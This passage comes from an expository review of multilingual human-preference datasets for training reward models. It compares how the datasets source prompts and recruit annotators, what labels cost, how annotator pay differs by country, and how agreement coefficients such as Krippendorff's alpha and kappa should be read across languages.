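NVIDIA and Meta both took their prompts from elsewhere, either from ChatGPT users or from English. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write 20 prompts in each of ten Indian languages: Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. In each language, five prompts are about health, five about money and ten about local culture. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors become prominent in the politics of neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. A Telugu prompt is about why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. None of the prompts is a translation, and Meta's template about holidays would not have produced either of these two.

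Watts and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, worked with Karya, an Indian company that recruited, trained and screened the annotators. Karya employs people from every Indian state and concentrates on rural and marginalised communities. All the annotators were native speakers of the language they judged. The study collected no other information about them, so the data don't show how many came from rural areas.

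Annotators worked on smartphones, so the researchers limited answers to 300 words. Each annotator read a question and two anonymous answers, chose one or called a tie, and recorded a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds. Speaking is easier than writing a justification in English, and it lets people who seldom type take part. Three annotators per language gave feedback, and most had never worked with a language model's answers before. They found comparing answers simple but rating single answers harder, partly because they had to search the web to check whether a claim was invented.

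Karya told annotators to call a tie only when they had to. If one answer was 30 or 40 per cent relevant with some spelling mistakes and the other was garbage, they were to choose the first. NVIDIA's annotators could reject such a pair, and a single rejection removed it. The difference matters in languages that models write badly. Odia and Tamil annotators reported so many grammatical errors that the answers were hard to read, and a rule like NVIDIA's might have discarded many of their pairs.

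Three people judged each pair of answers and the majority decided, with three different verdicts counting as a tie. The number of pairs is large because every model was compared with every other model on every prompt. Hindi had 20 models and 20 prompts, which gives 190 pairings per prompt and 3,800 comparisons in all. The researchers repeated a tenth of these with the answers swapped, bringing the total to 4,180. Across the ten languages they collected labels on 21,690 comparisons, but from only 200 prompts. That suits their purpose of ranking models and testing GPT-4 as a judge. Training a reward model on these comparisons would repeat each question more than a hundred times on average, and the model might learn little about other questions.

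*INDOPREF* is better balanced for training, with 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) adapted its mathematics and programming problems from educational and online sources and based its summarising tasks on real articles and essays. Native speakers wrote many of the other prompts from scratch. Two separate groups of native speakers then rated all five answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked an overall favourite.

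IndoPref derives its pairs from these judgments, not from direct comparisons of two answers. Five answers make ten pairs, so 522 prompts could have produced 5,220. About a fifth are missing, presumably because equal ratings gave no preference. Fluency is one of only two scales, whereas in HelpSteer3 a small language mistake could at most break a tie. IndoPref has no separate scale for truth. Its other scale, relevance, measures how well an answer meets the intent of the prompt, and annotators must decide for themselves whether a well-written answer with a wrong fact does so. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow part of the population.

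### What changes between countries when the language stays the same

The programmes described so far pay a few native speakers to represent everyone who speaks a language. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much the choice of people matters. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants for online studies. They matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English, so PRISM provides no evidence of how speakers of other languages would judge text in those languages.

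Each participant held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, each in at most 50 words. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that earlier numbers would not influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer, because they wanted to record how people differ. NVIDIA's many pages of instructions, by contrast, are meant to get different people to give the same label.

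Model rankings varied with the participants' country. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since rankings differ noticeably between samples of only 100 people. Participants in different regions also raised different topics. But the differences cannot come from the quality of a model's Hindi or Swahili. If a programme finds that speakers of two languages have different preferences, the cause may therefore be a difference between countries.

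### Offering people answers that differ

Annotators can express a preference only between the answers they see. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one reader may want words about faith and another secular comfort. When both candidate answers are secular, a religious reader's label doesn't show that they wanted words about faith. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula learns from the difference between two answers, so it cannot learn this preference from such pairs, however many annotators label them.

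*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts and had them and their answers professionally translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Indian participants read Hindi or English. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers were written to differ in values, for instance one traditional, one secular and one balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model.

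Preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' answers did not. The researchers scored answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. In English, all 21 models tested favoured secular and self-expressive values, and only 41 per cent of participants' scores were at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. An AI judge based on GPT-4o classified the answers, and it was right on 80 to 91 per cent of those whose values the researchers knew.

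To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues had one model write four in a single reply and instructed it to represent diverse values. When the four answers were written separately, 15 per cent of sets contained a traditional answer, compared with 60 per cent when they were written together. The share containing an answer centred on security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. Explanations accompany 44 per cent of the annotations.

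The same limit applies to language quality. If two Hindi answers both sound translated, a native speaker can only pick the less stiff one, and the reward model gets no example of natural Hindi. HelpSteer3, MENLO and IndoPref draw the answers to a prompt from different models, which helps only as far as those models write differently. Asking one model for four distinct styles is an obvious thing to try, but a model that cannot write natural Hindi may not do so when asked.

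### What each choice favours

The table gives the design of each programme. For Zhang and colleagues, it describes the YouGov survey, which is separate from the Community Alignment dataset.

| Programme | Languages | Source of prompts | Who may annotate | People per item | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 multilingual, Wang and colleagues | 13 | Messages that users typed to ChatGPT | Fluent speakers | 3 to 5 | −3 to +3, without zero |
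| MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues | 47 varieties | English templates, localised | Native speakers from the region | At least 3 | 1 to 5 for each answer |
| Pariksha, Watts and colleagues | 10 Indian languages | Native speakers, 20 per language | Native speakers working for Karya | 3 | One answer, the other, or a tie |
| IndoPref, Wiyono and colleagues | Indonesian | Native speakers, partly adapting existing material | Native speakers | Two groups | 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, plus a favourite |
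| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | English only | The participants themselves | English speakers on Prolific | 1 | Slider, 1 to 100 |
| YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 60 everyday prompts, translated | Nationally representative samples | About 5,000 | One of four answers |

Messages from real users overrepresent the needs and languages of people who already use chatbots. Templates make languages easier to compare. MENLO has versions of the same questions in every variety, so a low rating in Swahili and a high one in Danish at least concern the same task. Prompts written in the language are better suited to local subjects, but a gap between Kannada and Telugu in Pariksha could come from the questions as easily as from the models.

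Requiring only fluency makes recruitment easier, especially for a language whose speakers are scattered or rarely online. Requiring annotators to live in the region favours a sense of tone and local knowledge, though it excludes emigrants, who may have grown up with the language but lost touch with current usage. Working conditions also affect who takes part. Even among speakers of the same language, a task done by voice on a phone reaches people whom a task requiring justifications in English does not.

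With a fixed number of judgments, a programme can either cover many prompts or collect enough judgments on each to measure disagreement. The YouGov participants made 300,000 choices about 60 prompts, while NVIDIA covered 8,063 multilingual pairs with between 24,000 and 40,000 judgments. If 60 per cent of all speakers would prefer answer A to answer B, the majority among three randomly chosen annotators picks A only 65 per cent of the time, and among five, 68 per cent. About a third of the labels on such pairs would therefore contradict most speakers. More pairs are usually still better for training a reward model, because these errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels. Measuring how divided Brazilians are about a particular answer requires hundreds of them to judge it.

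The rating scale and its instructions also influence which answers win. Choosing between two answers is quick and can be done on a phone, while separate ratings for qualities such as grammar and accuracy show why an answer lost. NVIDIA's scale has no option for a tie, and annotators must choose the shorter of two equally good answers. Pariksha's instructions did not mention length, and its annotators slightly preferred longer answers, though less so when the difference exceeded a hundred words. A reward model trained on labels from both programmes could learn that Chinese readers prefer short answers and Tamil readers prefer long ones, even though the difference came partly from the instructions.

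## What does one label cost?

The price of a preference label depends on how long a judgment takes, what the annotator earns, how many people judge each pair, and how many pairs survive the checks afterwards. An organiser can combine these in one formula:

cost of one usable pair = (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly pay × judgments per pair × (1 + overhead) / share of pairs kept

A judgment is one person's verdict on one pair of answers. Overhead is the cost of recruitment, annotator training, software and the vendor's margin, as a fraction of wages. The share of pairs kept is the fraction used to train the reward model. The organiser also pays for pairs that annotators reject or disagree about too strongly.

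As an illustration, suppose a judgment takes 10 minutes, annotators earn $12 an hour, four people judge each pair, overhead is 30 per cent and the organiser keeps 80 per cent of the pairs. One judgment costs $2 in wages, four cost $8, and overhead raises that to $10.40. Dividing by 0.8 gives $13 for each pair kept. At that price, the 8,063 multilingual pairs in HelpSteer3 would have cost about $105,000.

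### Which factor matters most

Doubling the minutes, the pay or the number of judgments doubles the price of a label. Overhead and the share of pairs kept have less effect within plausible limits. Doubling overhead to 60 per cent raises the price from $13 to $16, and keeping only 60 per cent of the pairs raises it from $13 to about $17.

Annotation time varies most, and the organiser largely controls it through the design of the task. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report an average of about 2,100 characters of earlier conversation and 1,160 characters per answer. Reading the conversation and both answers, some 700 words in a European language, takes about three minutes. If annotators then only clicked on the better answer, a usable pair would cost $3.90, with the other numbers as before. But NVIDIA's guidelines also require 50 to 250 words on how helpful each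 answer is, plus a short justification of the preference. Writing all this at 20 words a minute takes 5 to 28 minutes, which raises the cost to between $11 and $40 per usable pair before any fact-checking. Part of that cost is for the explanations, which are useful data in addition to the preference label.

The number of judgments per pair also differs widely. Pariksha used three. NVIDIA collected three to five and discarded up to two. MENLO collected about 12.6 annotations per pair. If an annotation is a rating of one answer, about six people judged each pair, and with the other numbers from the example, a label would cost about $20. If an annotation covers both answers, a label would cost about $41.

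Organisers can lower the cost of a label by showing annotators more answers at once. An annotator who rates five answers to a prompt, as in IndoPref, reads two and a half times as much as one who compares two, but produces up to ten pairs instead of one. The reading time per pair therefore falls by up to three quarters. Like the pairs from OpenAssistant's rankings, these pairs are not independent, so ten of them give less information than ten separate comparisons.

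The price per usable pair also depends on how many pairs are ties (labelled 0), because NVIDIA did not train reward models on them. If a fifth of the pairs kept in the example were ties, that price would rise from $13 to about $16.

### What a rare language adds

The formula uses the same cost for every pair, but the organiser must first find annotators and train someone to supervise them, and these costs barely depend on the number of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one or two expert annotators per language. Experts also cost more per hour, about twice as much as ordinary assessors in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine-translation evaluation.

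If an expert works 40 hours at $24, twice the rate in the example, and recruitment costs another $1,040, the total is $2,000. This adds about 83 cents to the price of each of the roughly 2,400 Chinese pairs in HelpSteer3, but about $12 to each of its roughly 170 Indonesian pairs, nearly doubling their price. Indonesian is widely spoken, and for a language with few speakers online, recruitment would also take longer.

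Annotators also need training, and many do little work afterwards. More than 6,400 people produced the 40,476 pairs in all parts of HelpSteer3. That is roughly 20 to 30 judgments each, or three to five hours of work at ten minutes per judgment, so one paid hour of training per person would add 20 to 30 per cent to wages. In *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), a South Korean study that compared language learners with native speakers, participants received 10,000 won (about $7.70) for an hour of training, in which they watched a video and read the manual. The paper recommends recruiting learners when native speakers are unavailable, but notes that learners may be just as hard to find for languages that few people study.

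Annotators in small languages also spend time waiting, because there are too few tasks to fill a working day. If a vendor pays an annotator for four hours but has only three hours of work, the price of each label rises by a third. If it pays only for completed tasks, the annotator isn't paid for the fourth hour. The company Translated, which ran the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs so that they spend less unpaid time looking for work.

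### What annotators earn

The large programmes describe their pay policies, but these descriptions include no pay amounts, price per label or total budget. According to Wang and colleagues, active annotators at Translated earn at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI sets pay by project, skills required and regional living costs, and lists the pay on its platform. Whitehouse and colleagues write only that third-party services recruited the annotators and that pay followed "local regulations".

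*MultiMUC* (2024), a multilingual dataset for extracting facts from text, gives a price per item. Students at Johns Hopkins University shared $720 for 2,450 tasks in each language, or 29 cents a task. To earn $12 an hour at that rate, a student would have to finish a task every 88 seconds. That might be enough time to choose between two short answers, but not to fill in NVIDIA's form.

Other papers give hourly or daily rates. *CARE* (2025) paid university students fluent in Chinese or Arabic to compare answers to cultural questions, and Üstün and colleagues paid evaluators to compare the Aya model's answers with those of other models. For *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), an outside company supplied judges, and three of them scored each model-written text. The remaining papers paid for simpler labels. *Evaluating the Capabilities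 of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) paid native speakers to mark emotions, and *GENDIS* (2026) paid nationals of India, Kenya and Nigeria to label YouTube comments.

Job advertisements give an idea of commercial rates. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators, advertises a maximum rate for each language. The table uses seven of its advertisements: *Earn Up to $7.50/hr Speaking Indonesian*, *Fluent in Gujarati?*, *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* (for Telugu), *Fluent in Malay?*, *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*, *Fluent in Finnish?* and *Fluent in Dutch?*. It also uses four advertisements from job boards and similar sites: Hirebase's *Danish Content AI Evaluator* and *Norwegian Content AI Evaluator*, Remotive's *Telugu AI Data Trainer* (2025) and Localization Academy's *German Speaker*. The last column applies each rate to the worked example and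 leaves the other four numbers unchanged.

| Source | Who and where | Pay per hour, US$ | Illustrative cost of a usable pair, US$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE*, 2025 | Students fluent in Chinese or Arabic | 18 | 19.50 |
| Üstün and colleagues, 2024 | Cohere's evaluators | 30 Canadian, about 22 | 24 |
| *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, 2023 | Judges in several countries | 14 to 30 | 15 to 32.50 |
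| *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding*, 2024 | Native speakers, pay compared with Ethiopian wages | About 6 | 6.50 |
| *Rethinking Annotation*, 2022 | Learners and native speakers, South Korea | Above 7.04 | Above 7.60 |
| *GENDIS*, 2026 | India | 4.40 a day, about 0.55 | 0.60 |
| *GENDIS*, 2026 | Nigeria | 8.60 a day, about 1.10 | 1.20 |
| *GENDIS*, 2026 | Kenya | 10.47 to 13.92 a day, about 1.30 to 1.70 | 1.40 to 1.90 |
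| Outlier, 2026 | Indonesian, in Indonesia | Up to 7.50 | 8.10 |
| Outlier and Outlier | Gujarati; Telugu | Up to 7.50 | 8.10 |
| Outlier, 2026 | Malay, in Malaysia | Up to 11 | 12 |
| Outlier | Mandarin, in the US, Canada and the UK | Up to 20 | 21.70 |
| Outlier, 2026, and Outlier | Finnish, in Finland; Dutch | Up to 30 | 32.50 |
| Hirebase and Hirebase | Danish, in Denmark; Norwegian, in Norway | 28; 30 | 30; 32.50 |
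| Remotive, 2025 | Telugu, anywhere | 6 to 10 | 6.50 to 11 |
| Localization Academy | German, rate depends partly on location | 6 to 65 | 6.50 to 70 |

The daily rates are based on an assumed eight-hour day. On that assumption, an Indian annotator for *GENDIS* earned about $6 for the whole job, which took 10 to 12 hours.

The gap between Indonesian and Finnish rates reflects the type of work as well as location. The Indonesian work consists mostly of talking to a voice model and scoring recorded conversations, while for Finnish, Outlier wants professional translators, writers or people with a relevant degree. Malay is a closer comparison, since speakers of Malay and Indonesian can largely understand each other. The maximum rate is $11 for Malay and $7.50 for Indonesian. Outlier's rates are all maximums, and it may pay less during onboarding and overtime phases, though bonuses add 7.5 per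 cent on average.

### What volunteer labels cost

With volunteers, the hourly pay in the formula is zero, but the organiser still has to build and run a website and keep people coming back. The published accounts of Aya describe this work in detail but don't include its cost. If, for illustration, a year's work by developers and coordinators cost $300,000, Aya's 204,114 instruction pairs would have cost about $1.50 each.

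The cost per pair varies widely around this average. If the $300,000 were divided evenly over the 101 languages on Aya's list, each would get about $3,000. A Malagasy pair would then have cost 20 cents and a Kurdish pair $38, which is more than a paid pair in the worked example. About $110,000 would have gone to the 37 languages with too few contributions for the release. Volunteers are therefore cheapest in languages that attract many of them, and paying annotators can be cheaper in the others.

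Public voting sites also pay for computing. compar:IA sends each prompt to two models and has received about 2.4 prompts per vote, so it generates nearly five answers per vote. The ban on training with proprietary models' answers at least doubles the number of answers generated per usable vote.

### Should pay depend on where the annotator lives?

Most of these organisations pay by location in some form. They can argue that the same wage is worth far more in some countries than in others. The $6 an hour in the emotion study is close to what people with a master's degree earn in Ethiopia. The $18 that *CARE* paid is three times as much and might draw teachers or nurses away from their work there. Supporters also compare labelling with other local jobs. Mike Volpi, whose firm invested in Scale AI, told Bloomberg in 2019 that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café is a better job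 than pulling a rickshaw, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lower wages also buy more labels on a fixed budget. In the worked example, $100,000 buys about 12,300 pairs at $7.50 an hour and about 3,100 at $30.

Critics answer that the work is the same wherever the annotator lives. Ankers-Brailsford, in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a student policy report, recommends a global rate of pay. In HelpSteer3, 5.0 per cent of the multilingual annotators were in France and 2.1 per cent in Benin. If a vendor pays a French speaker in Benin less than one in France for the same judgment, it has a reason to buy more French labels in Benin. Wage differences then partly determine which French the reward model scores highly.

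Accounts of what workers earn also differ. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that Outlier mostly does not pay for training and meetings. One language worker in Portugal estimated the real rate at about $4 an hour once unpaid time is counted. Both accounts can be true if the company counts only paid hours. In that case, an organiser who relies on the official rate would underestimate the cost of a label, because that rate leaves out the annotators' unpaid work.

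The budget argument against higher pay is weakest for the languages with the fewest labels. Raising pay from $7.50 to $30 for all of the roughly 170 Indonesian pairs in HelpSteer3 would add about $4,100 in the worked example. Doing the same for hundreds of thousands of pairs would cost millions, and a laboratory might respond by buying fewer. One compromise is a common minimum rate. Prolific, the platform that recruited PRISM's participants, requires at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12, according to *Data Annotation Costs by Country* (2026), a comparison by the recruitment firm Second Talent. Even Prolific's minimum is higher than the top rate Outlier advertises for Indonesian or Gujarati.

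Large pay gaps between countries can also make the labels less reliable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms, where buyers hope to earn Western wages. Outlier checks identity and language skills when someone signs up, but a bought account has presumably already passed those checks. A lab that pays $30 an hour for a Finn's judgment may get the opinion of someone who has never lived in Finland and perhaps does not read Finnish well.

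## How far do native speakers agree, and does it differ by language?

A label from someone who clicks without reading looks like any other, so organisers give the same item to several people and compare their labels. The simplest measure is how often two people give the same label, but this is hard to interpret. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time, and two people who call nearly every answer "good" agree nearly always. Researchers therefore use coefficients that compare observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The coefficients below equal 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance.

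### How the coefficients work

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if not everyone labels every item:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels that different people gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, and for ratings from 1 to 5 it is often the squared difference, so a 5 against a 1 counts 16 times as much as a 5 against a 4. The average squared difference between two ratings is twice their variance, so alpha is also 1 minus the variance of ratings of the same answer divided by the variance of all ratings. If these variances are 0.5 and 1.0, alpha is 1 − 0.5/1.0 = 0.5.

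Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa has the same form but compares two annotators at a time:

kappa = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), with w(i,j) = (i − j)²

O(i,j) is the share of items that the first annotator labelled i and the second labelled j. E(i,j) is the share expected if the two chose independently, each with their usual mix of labels. On the scale in HelpSteer3, a −3 against a +3 counts 36, while a −1 against a +1 counts 4. A −3 against a −1 also counts 4, although these two annotators prefer the same answer. The direction of a preference matters most for training a reward model, so kappa gives equal weight to disagreements with quite different consequences. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier English dataset from the same series, used kappa rather than alpha because it had about 1,000 annotators, and the same people rarely judged the same items.

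Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on unordered categories and allows more than two annotators. It counts any two different verdicts as complete disagreement, so "A is better" is as far from "tie" as it is from "B is better".

### The published figures

| Programme | What people judged | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues | Single answers, 1 to 5 | Alpha | 0.84 overall; fluency 0.82, localised tone 0.83, localised factuality 0.84, tone 0.86 |
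| Pariksha, Watts and colleagues | Two answers: A, B or tie | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 overall; cultural prompts 0.50, others 0.57 |
| Pariksha, Watts and colleagues | Single answers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 overall; cultural prompts 0.47, others 0.49 |
| HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues | Two answers, −3 to +3 | Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa | Multilingual 0.857; general 0.896, science 0.894, programming 0.897 |
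| IndoPref, Wiyono and colleagues | Single answers, 1 to 5 | Alpha | Relevance 0.965; fluency 0.862 |

Whitehouse and colleagues list their own 0.84 and Pariksha's 0.54 in the same column of a table and conclude that MENLO reaches higher agreement than earlier work. But the 0.54 is a Fleiss' kappa on a choice between three options, and much of the difference could come from the choice of coefficient. If Pariksha's annotators chose A, B and tie equally often, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 means that two annotators disagreed about 31 per cent of the time. If all these disagreements were between a tie and a preference for A or B, the same votes would have a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77.

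Ties probably account for many of the disagreements. Annotators still picked a winner in 53 per cent of comparisons where both answers had been marked as containing invented claims. When both answers are bad, choosing the less bad one and calling a tie are both reasonable, but Fleiss' kappa counts them as disagreement.

Researchers' labels for these numbers don't help much either. Watts and colleagues call 0.54 "moderate" in their text but write in a footnote that values above 0.45 generally count as strong. Wang and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.8.

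MENLO's alpha also measures agreement on ratings, not preferences. If one annotator rates two answers 4 and 3 and another rates them 3 and 4, their ratings of each answer differ by only one point, but they prefer different answers. A reward model trained on preference pairs would get contradictory labels from these two annotators.

IndoPref's alphas measure agreement between two groups of annotators. If each group's ratings were averaged, some individual error would cancel out, making the alphas higher than they would be between individuals. If each group had three people, a group alpha of 0.862 would correspond to about 0.68 between two individuals.

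### What happens when outliers are removed first

Wang and colleagues report kappa for the data that remained after filtering, and they name the filter as one reason for the high values. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, for example, the filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, so the two people who preferred the second answer affect neither the label nor kappa. The label becomes −2, whereas the average of all five is −0.4, which would have rounded to 0, a tie. The average squared difference between two labels falls from 6.6 among all five annotators to 0.67 among the remaining three.

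With five annotators, requiring the three closest labels to be within 2 points of each other never removes a pair. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five labels must favour the same answer, and labels that favour the same answer differ by at most 2 points.

The filter can produce a high kappa even when the labels are random. If five people each pick one of the six options at random, the three closest labels have a weighted kappa of about 0.89. With three random annotators, the spread rule discards 72 per cent of the pairs, and the rest have a kappa of about 0.83. A filtered kappa between 0.857 and 0.897 is therefore not enough to tell careful annotators from random ones.

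Other evidence suggests that the annotators in this series of datasets were not choosing at random. *HelpSteer2* reports a kappa of 0.465 for initial helpfulness ratings, well above the zero expected from chance. The value rose to 0.706 after several quality measures, which included keeping the three closest of up to five ratings. For coherence, the reported values run from 0.169 to 0.428. The initial values are a better measure of how far people agree, while the later ones measure the consistency of the labels the researchers chose to keep.

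### What happens when languages are pooled

Alpha can also rise when researchers calculate it for several languages at once. Suppose two languages each have the variances from the earlier example, 0.5 within answers and 1.0 overall, so alpha is 0.5 in both. If the average rating is 2 points higher in one language, pooling them adds 1.0 to the overall variance and raises alpha to 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. The increase reflects only the difference in average ratings between the languages, which may exist because models write one language better or because its annotators are more generous. That difference doesn't help train a reward model on pairs whose answers are both in the same language.

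The 0.84 that Whitehouse and colleagues describe as an average cannot be the plain average over languages. Their appendix gives alphas for 45 of the 47 language varieties, with a mean of 0.82. American English and Taiwanese Chinese are missing, and even perfect agreement in both would raise the mean only to 0.83. The same gap appears within each quality. The mean over the listed varieties is 0.80 for fluency and 0.84 for tone, while the headline values are 0.82 and 0.86. The headline values probably pool the languages. The effect is small, and if alpha uses squared differences, average ratings that vary between languages by about 0.4 points would be enough to produce it.

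Another MENLO figure is harder to reconcile with an alpha of 0.84. On average over the 47 varieties, only 80 per cent of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one point of each other. The other 20 per cent differed by at least two points, which adds at least 0.8 to the average squared difference. The published standard deviation of the ratings is 1.20, so the expected squared difference between two ratings drawn at random is 2.88. If alpha uses squared distances, it can be at most 1 − 0.8/2.88 = 0.72, or about 0.78 if 1.20 is the standard deviation of averaged ratings. Either the alpha uses another distance or the two figures come from different sets of ratings. The 80 per cent is easier to interpret, and it suggests that native speakers with detailed instructions still differ by at least two points on about one pair of ratings in five.

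The two measures also rank the qualities differently. Tone has the highest alpha, 0.86, but the lowest share of ratings within one point, 77 per cent. Fluency has the lowest alpha, 0.82, and a share of 82 per cent. Ratings for tone vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.35 compared with 1.11 for fluency. This makes the expected disagreement larger, so the same observed disagreement gives a higher alpha. Fluency ratings vary less because most answers in MENLO are fairly fluent, with an average rating of 4.01. Low variation may also explain why fluency has a lower alpha than relevance in IndoPref.

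### Differences between languages

MENLO's alphas, averaged over the four qualities, range from 0.79 to 0.85 across languages. Gujarati and Swahili are highest at 0.85, followed by Greek and Indonesian at 0.84. Czech, Russian and European Spanish are lowest at 0.79. So agreement is no lower in languages with little text online. Alphas for single qualities vary more, from 0.73 for fluency in Australian English to 0.90 for tone in Indonesian.

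Most of these differences between varieties could be chance, because each variety has only about 270 rated answers. With three to six ratings per answer and a true alpha of 0.82, the sampling error in a variety's average is about 0.015. The 45 published averages have a standard deviation of 0.014, about what sampling error alone would produce if agreement were equally high everywhere. For a single quality in one variety, the error is about 0.03, so one low value such as 0.73 is weak evidence that Australians disagree more about fluency.

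Agreement is also similar across varieties of the same language. It is 0.83 for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.82 for European Portuguese. For Hindi, it is 0.83 in the language's own script and 0.82 in Latin letters. Mexican Spanish, at 0.82, is slightly above European Spanish.

The changes that Whitehouse and colleagues made after their pilot affected agreement more than the choice of language did, though not everywhere. For localised tone, the share of ratings within one point rose from 74 to 92 per cent in both German and Hindi, from 75 to 84 in Bengali and from 71 to 79 in Russian, but fell from 79 to 71 in Italian. Clearer instructions can explain what counts as an appropriate tone but can't supply missing local knowledge, and agreement on localised factuality was 78 per cent in both the pilot and the full dataset.

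In Pariksha, Watts and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about cultural prompts (0.50) than about prompts on health and money (0.57). When annotators rated single answers, agreement was similar in all ten Indian languages.

### Why the multilingual labels in HelpSteer3 look different

HelpSteer3's multilingual part has a lower kappa than the other parts, 0.857 against 0.894 to 0.897. The clustering of its labels near "equal" is enough to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute this clustering either to hedging by Translated's annotators or to easier prompts. Labels in the multilingual part have a standard deviation of 1.70, compared with 2.04 in the general part. Combined with the kappas, these figures imply that the average squared difference between two annotators' labels was about 0.9 in both parts. Kappa is lower in the multilingual part because less disagreement was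 expected by chance, so the gap isn't evidence that people agree less in languages other than English. This comparison covers only the labels left after the filter removed outliers.

Hedged labels also occur in English, as in the earlier dataset HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels cluster near "equal" with a standard deviation of 1.72 and a kappa of 0.878. Its prompts came from ShareGPT, like the multilingual ones, while the general and science prompts came from a newer collection of conversations. This favours the explanation that older, simpler prompts led to answers of similar quality, but it does not rule out an effect of the vendor.

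If two answers to an easy question are nearly equal, the hedged label "slightly better" is correct, and a company that trains its annotators to give clear verdicts would make the data less accurate. But even a hedged label on this scale has to favor one answer, so two annotators who both see a tie may record −1 and +1, a squared difference of 4. The rule that the shorter answer wins a tie should prevent this, but then the apparent agreement comes from the rule.

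### Noise to filter out, or real differences?

If disagreement comes from mistakes, removing outliers improves the labels. Annotators get tired, misread prompts and miss errors. If an answer gives the wrong date for a match and one annotator out of five fails to notice, dropping that vote loses nothing. Wang and colleagues justify filtering out items with large disagreements by saying that these items are too subjective or that annotators missed something important, but the filter treats both causes alike. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that annotators may differ because of individual preferences, and presents its threshold of 2 points as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

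The opposite view is that people from different regions or groups often have good reasons to disagree. MENLO starts from the idea that native style depends on the audience, which supports this view. But for training and testing, Whitehouse and colleagues give each answer a single score, using an expert's rating where available and the annotators' average otherwise. They leave using the separate ratings to future work on plural values.

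Filtering can remove legitimate disagreement between regions, as Portuguese shows. The address form *você* is ordinary in most of Brazil but can sound brusque in Portugal, so a Brazilian and a Portuguese annotator may rightly disagree about the tone of the same answer. HelpSteer3 counts Portuguese as one language, and 3.5 per cent of its multilingual annotators were in Brazil and 1.4 per cent in Portugal. If these people judged the Portuguese pairs, most groups of five would have had a Brazilian majority, and the filter would have tended to drop the annotator from Portugal. MENLO avoids this by having speakers from each region judge their own variety, so its high alphas do not measure agreement between regions.

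Some of the disagreement in Pariksha also seems to reflect settled opinions. When Watts and colleagues repeated comparisons with the answers swapped, more than 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same on average. Two different annotators gave the same verdict only about 70 per cent of the time, assuming the three options were equally common. If all disagreement were random slips, the majority verdict of three annotators would have stayed the same in only about 85 per cent of the repeated comparisons. The figure above 90 per cent suggests that annotators repeated their own views, provided the same people judged both copies, though they may also have remembered their earlier verdicts.

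Organisers can separate noise from real differences by comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them. If annotators in Lisbon agree closely with one another, and so do those in Recife, but the two groups often disagree, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. This comparison requires several people from each region to judge the same answers, including answers written for the other region. It is expensive, and it is impossible for languages with only a handful of annotators. An organiser with two Kurdish annotators cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from dialect, personal taste or a mistake.

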